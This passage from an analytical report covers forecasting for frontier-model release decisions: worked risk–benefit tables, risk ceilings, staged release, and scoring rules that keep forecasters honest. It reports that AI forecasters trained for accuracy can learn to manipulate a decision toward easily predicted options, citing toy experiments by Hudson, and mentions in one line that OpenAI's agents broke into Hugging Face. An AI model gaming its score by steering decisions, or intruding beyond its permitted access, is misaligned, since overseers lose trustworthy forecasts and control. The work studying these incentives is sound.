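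All 54 forecasts cost $57 in total, but nobody will know the outcomes until the end of 2028. For three proposals, FutureSearch also asked a second AI agent, Claude Code, for forecasts. The agent put the chance of success without a grant at 25% for Transluce (compared with 21% in the original forecast), 55% for ControlAI (compared with 39%) and 28% for GPAI Policy Lab (compared with 11%). It accepted ControlAI's own count of its supporters, but it found favourable evidence about GPAI Policy Lab that FutureSearch's forecaster missed. The largest disagreement, 17 points, is bigger than the estimated gain for eleven of the 18 proposals. The estimated gains could still be right, since two forecasters can disagree about the baseline and agree about how much a grant would add.

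Assumptions about other donors also affect the estimated gain. The case study allows for other funders providing the money if the donor refuses, while the sample code in *Forecast a Decision* rules this out. Ruling it out lowers the forecast for the case where the donor refuses, so the donor's money appears to matter more.

The forecaster also researches all the funding levels together, which may exaggerate the differences between them. *The Impact of Joint versus Separate Prediction Mode on Forecasting Accuracy* found that people who considered several alternatives at once expected substantially larger changes in behaviour than people who considered only one, and were less accurate. The study tested people, so the result may not apply to a language model, but it matters for a developer's panel, where each forecaster answers for every option. The developer could ask each member of a second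 group about only one option and check whether the differences shrink.

### Forecasting the value of research

In a pilot, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, also asked how valuable success would be. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) sets out the method and defines a grant's "but for" impact as the expected value of a project with the grant minus its expected value without it. A developer makes the same comparison when it weighs a release against no release.

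FAS ran the pilot with Metaculus in autumn 2023, and Wu's *Predicting Progress* reports the results. Experts reviewed five proposals for large projects in the life sciences. They assumed that each project would receive $50 million over five years and estimated the chance that it would reach each of two milestones before 2031. They also scored the scientific and social impact of each milestone from 1 to 10, with each extra point doubling the impact. FAS received 19 complete reviews, three to six for each proposal.

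To combine the answers, Wu converts a score *s* into a value of 2ˢ and averages the scientific and social values. If the second milestone builds on the first, the project's expected value is

*u*₁ × P(first) + (*u*₂ − *u*₁) × P(second),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the two milestones. Applying the method to the average forecasts gives the figures below. Proposal 4 counts as one whose second milestone builds on the first, although its reviewers didn't all see it that way. Proposal 5 has two separate goals, so its expected value is just *u*₁ × P(first) + *u*₂ × P(second).

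| Proposal | Chance of first milestone | Value of first | Chance of second milestone | Value of second | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 195 | 41% | 301 | 200 |
| 2 | 88% | 49 | 36% | 246 | 114 |
| 3 | 68% | 111 | 34% | 238 | 118 |
| 4 | 72% | 55 | 47% | 76 | 50 |
| 5 | 55% | 73 | 40% | 53 | 61 |

For proposal 2, the second milestone accounts for 71 of the 114 points even though it will probably fail, so a reviewer who counted only likely successes would miss most of the project's value.

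The published formula for separate goals contains an error. Wu and Dworkin subtract (*u*₁ + *u*₂) × P(both) from the total, and Wu repeats this. But a project that reaches both goals earns both values, so the terms for P(both) cancel out. The mistake would cut proposal 5 from 61 to 34 and put it behind proposal 4.

A high score also doesn't mean that a project is good value for money. The second milestones of proposals 1 to 3 had scientific scores of about 8.2. A separate group of academics gave the average R01 grant, a common American grant for medical research, a score of 5.2. The three-point difference means eight times the impact, but each project would cost 25 to 50 times as much as an R01.

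The pilot showed that experts could complete such a review without help. Leaving aside complaints about the proposals themselves, two-thirds of the experts liked the process or thought it worth exploring. The pilot did not test whether their forecasts were accurate or led to better choices. There was no control group, and different people reviewed each proposal, so a high score might come from a generous reviewer. Some milestones were vague enough for a project to meet them on a technicality, which makes success more likely but less valuable. FAS had no money to award, so the forecasts that assume funding may never be checked against outcomes.

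The pilot also assumed that the projects had almost no chance of success without the grant, which was plausible for projects that universities and companies rarely attempt. But a developer making the same assumption would credit its release with all the benefits that rival models would have provided anyway.

The developer can combine the useful parts of both methods by forecasting a quantity under every option and then valuing that quantity separately. If forecasters expect programmers to repair 5,000 serious flaws with full release and 3,000 with no release, and the average repair prevents $1 million of damage, the cyber-defence benefit of full release is 2,000 × $1 million = $2 billion. People who disagree about the total can then see whether they disagree about the number of repairs or the value of each repair.

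### A worked trade-off

The figures in this example are hypothetical and separate from those in the earlier tables. The harm is now a cyberattack that shuts down electricity and payments in several countries. The earlier $1 billion attack would hardly matter here, because its expected cost of $20 million is tiny compared with billions of dollars in benefits. Restricted access keeps most of the benefit because the vetted customers include software makers, whose repairs reach everyone.

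An option's net value is its benefit minus the product of its added risk and the loss. If full release brings $10 billion more in benefits than no release and adds 2 percentage points to the probability of a $100 billion loss, it is worth $10 billion − 0.02 × $100 billion = $8 billion more than no release.

| Option | Benefit over no release | Probability of harm | Added risk | Net value, $100 billion loss | Net value, $500 billion loss |
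|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $10 billion | 3.0% | 2.0 points | $8 billion | $0 |
| Restricted access | $7 billion | 1.4% | 0.4 points | $6.6 billion | $5 billion |
| Three-month delay | $7.5 billion | 2.2% | 1.2 points | $6.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| No release | baseline | 1.0% | baseline | $0 | $0 |

Full release is best if the loss is $100 billion, and restricted access is best if it is $500 billion. The break-even loss, at which the two are equally good, is the difference in their benefits divided by the difference in their added risks:

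($10 billion − $7 billion) ÷ (2.0% − 0.4%) = $187.5 billion.

The board therefore only has to decide whether the loss would be above or below $187.5 billion, without estimating it exactly. Not releasing at all is the best option only if the loss exceeds $1.75 trillion ($7 billion ÷ 0.4%).

The break-even point is sensitive to small errors in the risk forecasts. If restricted access adds 1.2 points instead of 0.4, perhaps because vetting fails to keep out dishonest customers, the break-even point doubles to $3 billion ÷ 0.8% = $375 billion. The delay would then be better than restricted access however large the loss, since it has the same added risk and a larger benefit. The board would be choosing between full release and the delay, which break even at $2.5 billion ÷ 0.8% = $312.5 billion. An error of 0.8 points can change which options are worth considering, and the tenfold disagreements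 in Murray and colleagues' study suggest that estimates can easily be wrong by that much.

When forecasters disagree, the calculation should use the mean of their added-risk estimates, because the expected loss is an average. In the earlier example of three experts, who estimated added risks of 1.4, 0.1 and 0.1 points, the median is 0.1 but the mean is 0.53. For a potential loss of $500 billion, the expected loss is $0.5 billion using the median and about $2.7 billion using the mean. But one extreme forecaster can decide the result, so the board should read that person's reasons before relying on the mean.

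### Highest expected net benefit

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest net value. This rule weights every benefit and harm by its probability, and a developer that makes many small decisions this way will usually do well overall. In the table, full release has the highest net value if the loss is $100 billion, and restricted access does if the loss is $500 billion.

The argument from many decisions is weaker for catastrophes, because later successes can't make up for a loss that ends the series. The rule also requires combining deaths, lost services and scientific progress into a single value. Gan avoids this by reporting the value of AI services and the risk of catastrophe separately, which leaves the trade-off to the reader.

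### A ceiling on risk

A board can instead rule out every option whose risk exceeds a ceiling, then choose the most beneficial one left. If the ceiling is one point of added risk, only restricted access and no release remain, so the board chooses restricted access however large the loss from a catastrophe would be. The board doesn't have to estimate that loss, and people promoting a profitable release can't justify a high risk by predicting even larger benefits.

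If the loss is really $100 billion, this ceiling costs $1.4 billion in expected net value because it excludes full release. If restricted access added 1.2 points, the ceiling would do worse, ruling out everything except no release even though the delay is worth $6.3 billion. Raising the ceiling from 1.0 to 1.2 points would allow both options again.

The board also has to decide whether to limit total risk or added risk. A 2% ceiling on total risk would rule out full release and the delay option in this table. But if rival models raised the baseline from 1% to 2.5%, even not releasing the model would exceed the ceiling, and the board would have no permitted option. A ceiling on added risk avoids that problem but allows total risk to rise with each new model.

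The time period also needs care, because monthly risks accumulate. Gan cites a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit existential risk to 1% per company per month. A company that ran a constant 1% risk each month would reach about 11% over a year. Company policies usually define their thresholds by dangerous capabilities rather than by probabilities.

### Caution towards irreversible loss

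The argument for extra caution is that irreversible losses, such as deaths or the theft of model weights, are worse than financial losses of the same dollar value, which a society can recover from. The board could reflect this by giving irreversible losses extra weight. If it counts a $500 billion loss as $1 trillion, full release is worth −$10 billion, the delay −$4.5 billion and restricted access $3 billion. Restricted access then ranks first, and no release, worth zero, ranks second.

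A cautious board can still choose a more open option. Even if it doubled the weight of the loss, it would choose restricted access over no release. Withholding a model can also cause irreversible harm, such as deaths that earlier repairs to hospital software would have prevented. The board should give those deaths the same extra weight.

A rule that considers only the worst possible outcome would favor full release here, even though full release makes the attack three times as likely as no release does. The attack can happen under all four options, so every worst case includes the full loss, and full release has the largest benefit. Any sensible form of caution has to take the probabilities into account.

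If the board can't say how likely each size of loss is, it can choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses this approach to choose how a developer should divide its computing power before anyone knows how well safety research works. If the loss could be either $100 billion or $500 billion, the worst-case regret is $5 billion for full release, $3.5 billion for the delay, $8 billion for no release and $1.4 billion for restricted access.

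### Who gains and who bears the risk

The net values add up everyone's gains and losses, but the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. The developer earns revenue and its customers save time, while an attack on the electricity supply would also hurt people who have never used the model. The board should ask for separate estimates for the developer, its customers and everyone else.

These estimates can show why a company and the public would choose differently. Suppose the company receives 20% of the benefits and would bear 5% of a $500 billion loss, or $25 billion. Its own expected gain is then

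0.20 × $10 billion − 0.02 × $25 billion = $1.5 billion from full release, and

0.20 × $7 billion − 0.004 × $25 billion = $1.3 billion from restricted access.

Full release is better for the company, although restricted access is worth $5 billion more to society as a whole. The company would prefer full release until the total loss reached $750 billion, four times the public's break-even point. Its directors could therefore make a choice that is bad for the public even if they were completely honest about the risks.

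*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses how a regulator should deal with a company that gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

### The value of waiting for information

The worked table assumes that the board releases the model after three months whatever the tests show. The delay is worth more if the board can decide against release after seeing the results. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is fairly safe and would add 0.3 points of risk after the delay, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and would add 4.8. The weighted average is the 1.2 points in the table. With a loss of $500 billion, releasing the safe model is worth 7.5 − 1.5 = $6 billion, and releasing the dangerous one is worth 7.5 − 24 = −$16.5 billion.

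If the tests reveal which kind of model it is, the board can cancel the release of a dangerous one. The delay is then worth 0.8 × $6 billion = $4.8 billion instead of $1.5 billion. If the loss were only $100 billion, the right to cancel would be worth nothing, because releasing even the dangerous model would be worth 7.5 − 4.8 = $2.7 billion, so the board would release it whatever the tests showed.

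The board can also provide some of the benefits while it learns. Suppose it starts with restricted access, then moves to full release after three months if the tests go well and keeps access restricted if they go badly. Assume that benefits build up evenly, and that a year of restricted access adds 0.2 points of risk for a safe model and 1.2 for a dangerous one, which again matches the table's average. At a loss of $500 billion, the calculation is as follows:

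- If the model is safe, three months of restricted access and nine of full release produce $9.25 billion in benefits and add 0.35 points of risk, for a net value of $7.5 billion.
- If the model is dangerous, a year of restricted access is worth 7 − 6 = $1 billion.

The expected value is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 1 = $6.2 billion, more than any single option in the table.

That figure holds only if the tests are perfect. If they missed a dangerous model, it would be fully released without being repaired, and the risk could be higher than the 4.8 points assumed for a repaired one. Suppose the total added risk from an unrepaired model is 6.6 points, for a net value of 9.25 − 33 = −$23.75 billion. If the tests missed half of all dangerous models, the staged plan would be worth about $3.7 billion, less than keeping access restricted. The tests would have to catch about three-quarters of dangerous models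 for the staged plan to be better than restricted access.

Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning about a technology by doing, which means using it more widely and seeing what happens, from learning by waiting while evidence builds up at the current scale. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, a company can't reduce the scale later. Learning by waiting postpones the benefits, but it keeps open the option of stopping later, which has value even if expanding looks best on current evidence.

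Koh and Sanguanmoo favor an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how much the company can expand in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and raises it as evidence comes in. They prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result when the regulator doesn't know what the company may learn privately or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's. If the company expands up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the company stops short of the cap despite being more willing than society to take risks, it probably has a good reason, and society benefits from its restraint too.

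They also show that, for a technology with a finite number of possible scales, this is the only such policy a regulator would always have reason to carry through. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommends a simpler policy that combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on experiments.

The result supports releasing a model in stages and using new evidence to decide on each stage, but it doesn't show how large the stages should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them. They assume that a company can't reduce its scale, which fits published weights better than a model on the developer's own servers. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems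 had not caused significant harm.

The benefit of extra time depends on how well it is used. In Gan's main scenario, safety research must cut the final AI system's unprotected monthly risk by a factor of 57 to meet the risk ceiling. That requires halving the risk about 5.8 times, and each halving takes almost three months even if the developer devotes all its computing power to safety. The work would therefore take at least 17 of the 30 months allowed for the whole period. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. These figures rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments, since nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

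Waiting also leaves existing dangers in place. Gan distinguishes the risk of each month of operating a model from the risk of moving to a more capable one. A pause in development stops only the second. A developer that delays a release by three months while its staff keep using the model should therefore include three more months of risk from internal use.

A delay by one company may do little to reduce risk if others carry on. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company pausing alone could sacrifice years of work and drop out of the leading group without making anyone safer. For a single release, how much the company loses by waiting and how much the delay protects the public both depend on how soon a rival releases a comparable model. If the board votes on 1 February to wait until May, and a rival releases an equally dangerous model on 1 April, the delay keeps that capability from the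 public for only two months.

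## Why the option not taken is hard to score

Suppose the board in the running example pays its panel by Brier score and then restricts access. A panel member who put the risk from full release at 5% will earn the same as one who put it at 50%, because the board can't grade either forecast.

If the board had already decided, forecasters would have no reason to lie, but they would be careless about the options it was going to reject.

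A worse problem arises when the forecasts influence the choice. Some options are easier to predict than others, so a forecaster who is graded only on the option taken has a reason to favor the more predictable ones. On the 0-to-1 scale, an honest forecaster who gives an event probability *p* expects a Brier penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. For the attack, the expected penalty is 0.0475 under full release (5%) and 0.0291 under no release (3%). A forecaster who loses $1,000 per unit of penalty can therefore expect to lose about $18 less if the board withholds the model.

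Questions about benefits can create a stronger incentive. If programmers have a 50% chance of repairing 4,000 serious flaws under full release and a 2% chance under no release, the expected penalties are 0.25 and 0.0196, so withholding the model is worth $230 to the forecaster. On both questions, the forecaster gains by making release look bad.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) distinguish two ways a set of forecasts can be right. The set is observationally correct if it is right about every option the decision maker might still take after seeing it. It is counterfactually correct if it is right about the options the decision maker then has no chance of taking. The board needs both kinds of correctness because it compares the options with each other, but outcomes can confirm only observational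 correctness.

### How a forecaster gains by steering the choice

Othman and Sandholm (2010) illustrated the problem using an example with two options. A good outcome has a 50% chance under option 1 and a 25% chance under option 2, and the decision maker takes whichever option has the higher forecast. The forecaster's grade is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A perfect score is zero, and lower scores are worse.

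| Report | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option taken | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 25% | 1 | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 |
| Misreport | 20% | 25% | 2 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 |

The forecaster does better by understating option 1's chance of a good outcome, but this halves the decision maker's chance of getting one. The Brier score has the same flaw, because the misreport cuts the forecaster's expected penalty from 0.25 to about 0.19.

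Outcomes don't reveal the misreport, because the decision maker takes option 2 and its 25% forecast is right. If the forecaster did this in a hundred similar decisions, the good outcome would follow in about 25 of them, and the forecaster's record would look perfectly calibrated. Good calibration on the options taken therefore can't rule out this kind of manipulation.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Rubi Hudson, 2024) mainly concerns AI forecasters that developers train for accuracy. Such a system might pick up the habit without anyone intending it, if it searches for the forecast with the best expected score or if developers keep whichever systems score best.

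### The impossibility theorem

Othman and Sandholm proved that the flaw isn't peculiar to these two scores. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- There is one forecaster.
- The decision maker always takes the option with the highest forecast chance of success.
- The score is symmetric, meaning that it treats success and failure alike. A forecast of 80% followed by success scores the same as a forecast of 20% followed by failure.

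Under these assumptions, no scoring rule can both make honesty about the best option strictly optimal for the forecaster and remove every reason to lie about the others. For example, a symmetric, strictly proper rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected score on an option with a 25% chance of success as on one with a 75% chance, and a lower score on one with a 50% chance. If the choice is between 25% and 50%, the decision maker wants the 50% option, but the forecaster expects a better score if the 25% option is chosen.

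The theorem doesn't rule out every score. Othman and Sandholm constructed an asymmetric score that works, although they found that Winkler's existing family of asymmetric scores does not.

Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result for cases where nothing is known about how forecasts lead to choices. Ordinary scores can then fail even for the option taken. A board could cause this with a simple cutoff. Suppose hospitals have a 90% chance of repairing their software in time under full release and a 50% chance under restricted access, and the board approves full release only if the forecast is at least 95%. An honest forecaster ends up with restricted access and an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. One who claims 95% gets full release, with an expected penalty of

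0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² ≈ 0.09.

The forecaster gains by lying about the option that the board will grade. The theorem also covers decision makers who choose partly at random, if the score does not account for the randomness.

Decision markets are no better. Othman and Sandholm considered a market in which people trade with an automated market maker, and found that a trader can always gain by exaggerating. For example, let the market maker pay each trader for improving the log score of the current price. Option 1 stands at 50 cents, which is right, and option 2 at 5 cents, although its true chance is 25%. A trader who corrects option 2 to 25 cents earns nothing, because the decision maker takes option 1. If the trader pushes option 2 to 51 cents, the decision maker takes it, and the trader expects to earn

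0.25 ln(0.51 ÷ 0.05) + 0.75 ln(0.49 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 0.084.

Every remedy below changes one of the theorem's assumptions or gives the grader more information. Most also require that the forecasts affect the outcome only by influencing which option is chosen. If hospitals repaired their software because of a published forecast of 5%, the forecast would lower the risk it described, and there might be no correct number to report.

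### Choosing at random and scaling up the score

Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker choose by lottery, with every option having some chance, and divide the forecaster's score by the chance of the option taken. If the lottery picks option *a* with probability *φ* and the ordinary score is *s*, the forecaster receives

*s* ÷ *φ*.

Dividing the chosen option's score by *φ*, the probability of choosing that option, cancels the effect of that probability on average. The forecaster's expected score is then the sum of the ordinary expected scores for all the options, as if the decision maker could try every one.

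In Othman and Sandholm's example, the decision maker might use a lottery that gives the option with the higher forecast a 95% chance of being chosen and the other a 5% chance. An honest forecaster now scores −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255 on average. Understating option 1 at 20% still tilts the lottery towards option 2, but it lowers the forecaster's average score by 0.223, to −0.916 − 0.562 = −1.479. Honest forecasts are strictly best for both options.

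Some form of this division is unavoidable. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, restate a full description of the scores that work for a single forecaster and a known decision rule. Write *Q* for the forecaster's whole set of probabilities, *G* for any convex (bowl-shaped) function of it, *g* for the slopes of *G* at *Q*, and *D*ᵢ(*Q*) for the chance that the decision maker takes option *i*. The score when outcome *o* follows option *i* must be

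*G*(*Q*) − Σ *g* × *Q* + *g*ᵢₒ ÷ *D*ᵢ(*Q*),

where the sum runs over every option and outcome. Only the last term depends on what happens, and it contains the division. For an option with no chance of being taken, the slopes have to be zero, so the score can't reward accuracy about it.

This method makes payments large and erratic. It multiplies an option's score by 20 if the lottery picks that option 5% of the time, and by 1,000 if the lottery picks it 0.1% of the time. A forecaster who would normally risk $1,000 would then risk $20,000 or $1 million. The payments are right on average, but few people would accept the job with that much at risk.

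The announced chances must also match the actual ones. If the board announced a 5% chance of full release but would overrule the lottery half the time, the score for full release would carry only half its proper weight. Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether a decision maker who doesn't know the chances could estimate them without bias.

For a release, the method fails when the board needs it most, because forecasters know that no board would let a lottery release a model it thought dangerous. Hudson makes the same objection about sufficiently bad options in general. The board could leave full release out of the lottery, but only if it did so before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise, a forecaster could exaggerate the risk of full release until the board dropped it, and so avoid the 0.0475 that full release adds to the total expected penalty.

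The board can reasonably randomise among options it already finds acceptable. It could toss a coin between opening access on 1 February and 1 March, open a random half of its sales regions first, or draw lots for which vetted customers get a higher usage limit. If two options have equal chances, the score for the forecast on the chosen option only has to be doubled. These lotteries would give forecasters a reason to be honest about the effects of a month's delay or a wider access tier, but not about how full release compares with no release.

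### Contracts with larger payouts

A decision market can use the same correction. Decision markets usually cancel the bets on rejected options. *Securities Based Decision Markets* instead proposes that traders lose what they paid for those contracts, while a winning contract on the option taken pays $1 ÷ *φ*. If the lottery gives full release a 5% chance, a contract on an attack after full release pays $20. A trader who believes the risk is 5% values it at

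0.05 × 0.05 × $20 = 5 cents,

so the price can be read as a probability in the usual way. Because a lottery makes the choice, the price is also free of confounding.

This design changes who bears the large losses. In the paper's numerical example, a trader buys two contracts on one outcome of option 1 and one contract on an outcome of option 2, for about $2.05 in total. If option 1 has a 5% chance, the most each side could lose is as follows.

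| Design | Trader's worst loss | Organiser's worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score divided by the chance | $28.70 | $11.30 |
| Contracts that pay $1 ÷ *φ* | $2.05 | $37.90 |

Traders prefer the second design because they can never lose more than they paid. But the organiser can't limit its own losses in advance, since traders may buy any number of contracts on an unlikely option.

The paper suggests that outside insurers could take this risk. A trader who buys one contract on every outcome of an option in effect buys a lottery ticket that costs $1 and pays $1 ÷ *φ* if the decision maker takes that option. Insurers could sell such bundles without moving the forecasts, and their position would offset the organiser's. A developer would still need to find an insurer willing to bet on its release lottery, and the insurer would want proof that the lottery was fair.

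### Paying the forecaster for good results

Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by giving the expert a share of whatever the decision maker gets. In the two-option example, the expert could receive $1 if the good outcome happens. Honesty then earns the expert 50 cents on average, and the misreport only 25 cents. The decision maker needs no lottery and always takes the best option.

Under this payment rule, many false forecasts earn the expert as much as an honest one. The expert could report 90% for option 1 and 10% for option 2 without changing the choice or the payment. The decision maker therefore gets a sound recommendation but can't trust the probabilities that come with it.

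With only two outcomes, a small change fixes this for the option taken. The decision maker pays $1 for the good outcome and subtracts the Brier penalty in dollars. An honest expert whose option has a chance *p* of success expects

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,

which is always higher for an option with a better chance. Honesty in the example earns 25 cents, and steering towards option 2 earns at most about 6 cents. This score is asymmetric, which is how it avoids the theorem.

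Boeken and colleagues prove a version for any number of outcomes. They add an accuracy bonus to the expert's share and keep it smaller than the gap in expected payment between any two options, so the expert never gains by steering the decision toward a worse option whose outcome is easier to predict. The decision maker has to know in advance how small that gap could be. The bonus must be tiny when the options are close, which is when a board most wants forecasts.

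A release raises a further difficulty, because the payment has to reflect everything the board cares about. An expert paid only for the absence of an attack would always argue for no release. In the earlier trade-off with a $500 billion loss, the board could pay the expert one-millionth of the net value. Restricted access would then bring the expert an average of $7,000 − 1.4% × $500,000 = $0, compared with −$5,000 for either full release or no release and −$3,500 for the delay. With a fixed fee added to each of these amounts, the expert would still earn the most on average from the option that is best for the board.

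But the expert would have to hand over $500,000 after a catastrophe. If they could lose at most $50,000, full release would be worth $10,000 − 3% × $50,000 = $8,500 to them and restricted access only $6,300, so they would recommend full release. This is a serious problem for rare disasters, where almost the whole argument for caution is a loss so large that no individual could pay even a share of it.

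The board would also have to assign a single value to every possible result before it could write the contract. Hudson adds that the method can break down if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or how honestly they report it. The method therefore suits a decision with one main financial result better than a decision about a frontier model.

### Grading forecasters against each other

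Hudson drops the assumption of a single forecaster. Each person's score is their ordinary score minus the average score of the others:

*S*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − (sum of the other forecasters' scores) ÷ (*n* − 1).

The panel's scores add up to zero. An easier question raises everybody's score, so a forecaster who steers the board towards one gains no advantage over the rest of the panel.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, let the misreporter face one honest rival, and let the decision maker act on the more favourable forecast for each option. The misreporter puts option 1 at 20%, but the rival says 50%, so the decision maker still takes option 1. The misreporter expects

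(0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8) − (0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = −0.916 + 0.693 = −0.223,

compared with zero for honesty. Talking up option 2 doesn't help either. If the misreporter claimed 60% for it, the decision maker would take it, and the misreporter would expect to score 0.253 less than the rival.

Hudson proves that with two or more forecasters and this decision rule, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best option and all the forecasters report the truth about it. They have no reason to lie about the other options, and if one of them wildly overstated an option's risk, a rival could get that option chosen and outscore them. Hudson also shows that any symmetric score with these properties must have this zero-sum form.

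A safety-minded board would find it hard to act on the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster put the risk of an attack at 1% and another at 5%, the board would have to act on the 1%. A board with two forecasters can use the average instead, provided it ranks gambles as standard expected-utility theory requires. With three or more forecasters, one may be unable to undo the others' misreports. Hudson proposes occasionally leaving a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average. A panel of ten could do this in one decision out of ten, giving each member a 1% chance of exclusion from any given decision.

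To get strict honesty about rejected options as well, the board still needs some randomness, but it can limit the lottery to options it would accept if it knew the true risks. It never has to give a dangerous release any chance of being chosen. This is a large advantage over the earlier lottery, which had to include every option.

The method can also handle long lists of options. Four access tiers, four dates and four groups of regions make 64 possible release plans. The board could split them into two halves, ask the panel to compare the halves, keep the better one and repeat. After six rounds, one plan would remain. Hudson proves that forecasters stay honest throughout, even though early answers affect later questions.

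The main limit is that the proofs assume all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, which a developer's engineers and an outside panel don't. Suppose an outsider sincerely gives option 2 a 5% chance, while an insider knows the figure is 25%, and both know that option 1 has a 50% chance. If the insider is honest, the board takes option 1, and the insider earns nothing because both forecasts for it are equally accurate. By claiming 51% for option 2, the insider gets the board to choose it and expects to beat the outsider by 0.084, the same profit the trader made in the market, because the outsider knows less about that option. Giving every forecaster the same test results reduces this danger, and so does avoiding panels that mix insiders with outsiders.

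Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in a toy environment with eight options, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the options that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately designed the training so that each forecasting network could learn from its effect on the choice.

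Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became very accurate about the chosen option. Their accuracy across all the options rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Networks with zero-sum scores kept improving on both measures.

A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training in which forecasts had no effect on the choice. Hudson suspects this was because the decision maker tried a wider range of options during training. The results held with the Brier score, with averaged forecasts and with more than two forecasters.

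These experiments are a useful check that the incentive works on a learning system as well as in theory, but they involved no people, real events or rare catastrophes. Zero-sum scoring is still the easiest of these remedies for a developer to adopt. The developer can pay each panel member a fixed fee, adjusted by how far they score above or below the other members on the option taken. It doesn't have to release anything by lottery or assign a value to every outcome.

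### Subtracting the unpredictable part

Boeken and colleagues propose directly removing the reward for easy questions. The expected Brier penalty has two parts, *p*(1 − *p*) and (*p* − *f*)², where *p* is the true probability and *f* is the forecast. A forecaster can lower the first part by steering the choice, so the proposal drops it and penalizes only the second, the forecast's error, which is called the divergence. But the grader doesn't know *p*, which is needed to calculate the divergence.

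Repeated outcomes make it possible to estimate the divergence. If the decision maker observes the same option *n* times and the event happens in a share *p̂* of them, the penalty is

(*p̂* − *f*)² − *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ (*n* − 1).

Suppose ten companies get access and six of them fix a flaw within a month. A forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.1² − 0.24 ÷ 9 ≈ −0.017, and a forecast of 90% gets 0.3² − 0.24 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.063. A single estimate can be negative by chance, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true divergence, even with a small sample.

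In Othman and Sandholm's example, both the honest report and the misreport now have an expected penalty of zero. Steering brings no gain, but the lie about option 1 still carries no penalty, because nobody observes option 1's outcome. As with Hudson's method, the board needs a lottery if it wants strict honesty about options it would otherwise reject.

The formula divides by *n* − 1, so it needs at least two observations. A board votes once on a particular model and sees one outcome for the following year, so it can't collect two independent results for "full release of this model in February 2027". The method could work for forecasts about many similar customers or regions, where each is a separate observation and one's result doesn't affect another's, but it can't be used for the $1 billion attack.

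### Forecasters with a stake in the decision

So far we have assumed that forecasters care only about their scores. But many of the people who know most about a model also gain or lose from its release. They may hold shares in the developer, work for a rival or sell safety testing.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows how to offset such an interest. The expert receives

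a proper score − the expert's own benefit from the decision taken.

If full release would raise the value of an employee's shares by $50,000, the board deducts $50,000 from her payment whenever it approves full release. Her total gain then depends only on her accuracy. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes such an expert honest has this form.

Few employees would agree to a deduction like that. To ensure that the employee takes part whatever she expects the board to do, the board has to leave her at least as well off as she would be under the decision she prefers. It may therefore have to pay her $50,000 if it withholds the model. For an executive with $100 million at stake, the payment could be $100 million, which makes the scheme unworkable.

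The board may also misjudge her stake. If it knows each of her possible gains only to within $10,000, she could still gain up to $20,000 by misreporting, or up to $10,000 if the board estimates all of them in the same way, such as by always using the low end of the range. How far she would bend her forecast depends on how much she is paid for accuracy. If her possible gain from misreporting is limited to $10,000 and her payment falls by $1 million for each unit of the original 0-to-2 Brier score, she could shift her forecast of a yes-or-no event by up to seven percentage points. At $1,000 per unit, she could report any probability. The added risk of full release in the running example is only two points, so even the million-dollar contract allows too large an error.

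Experts are most tempted to misreport when the board is nearly indifferent between two options, but misreports also matter less in those cases than these figures suggest. Even so, Boutilier sensibly advises consulting experts who have little stake in the decision, who share the decision maker's interests, or whose employer can require them to answer.

The scheme also assumes that the outcome becomes known whichever decision is made. In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks about rain before choosing whether to hold a ceremony in a park or in a banquet hall owned by the forecaster's relative, and the choice of venue doesn't affect whether it rains. With a release decision, only the chosen option's outcome is observed, so the deduction addresses the forecaster's stake, but forecasts for the other options still can't be scored. The scheme best suits questions whose answers the developer's choice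 hardly affects, such as whether rivals will publish a comparable model by August.

A forecaster may also influence the people who do the grading. In the question set for the running example, a panel of investigators decides whether AI played a substantial part in an attack. If the investigators have read a persuasive forecast, they may lean towards its author's view. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, shows that honest advice remains the best policy if

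*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*.

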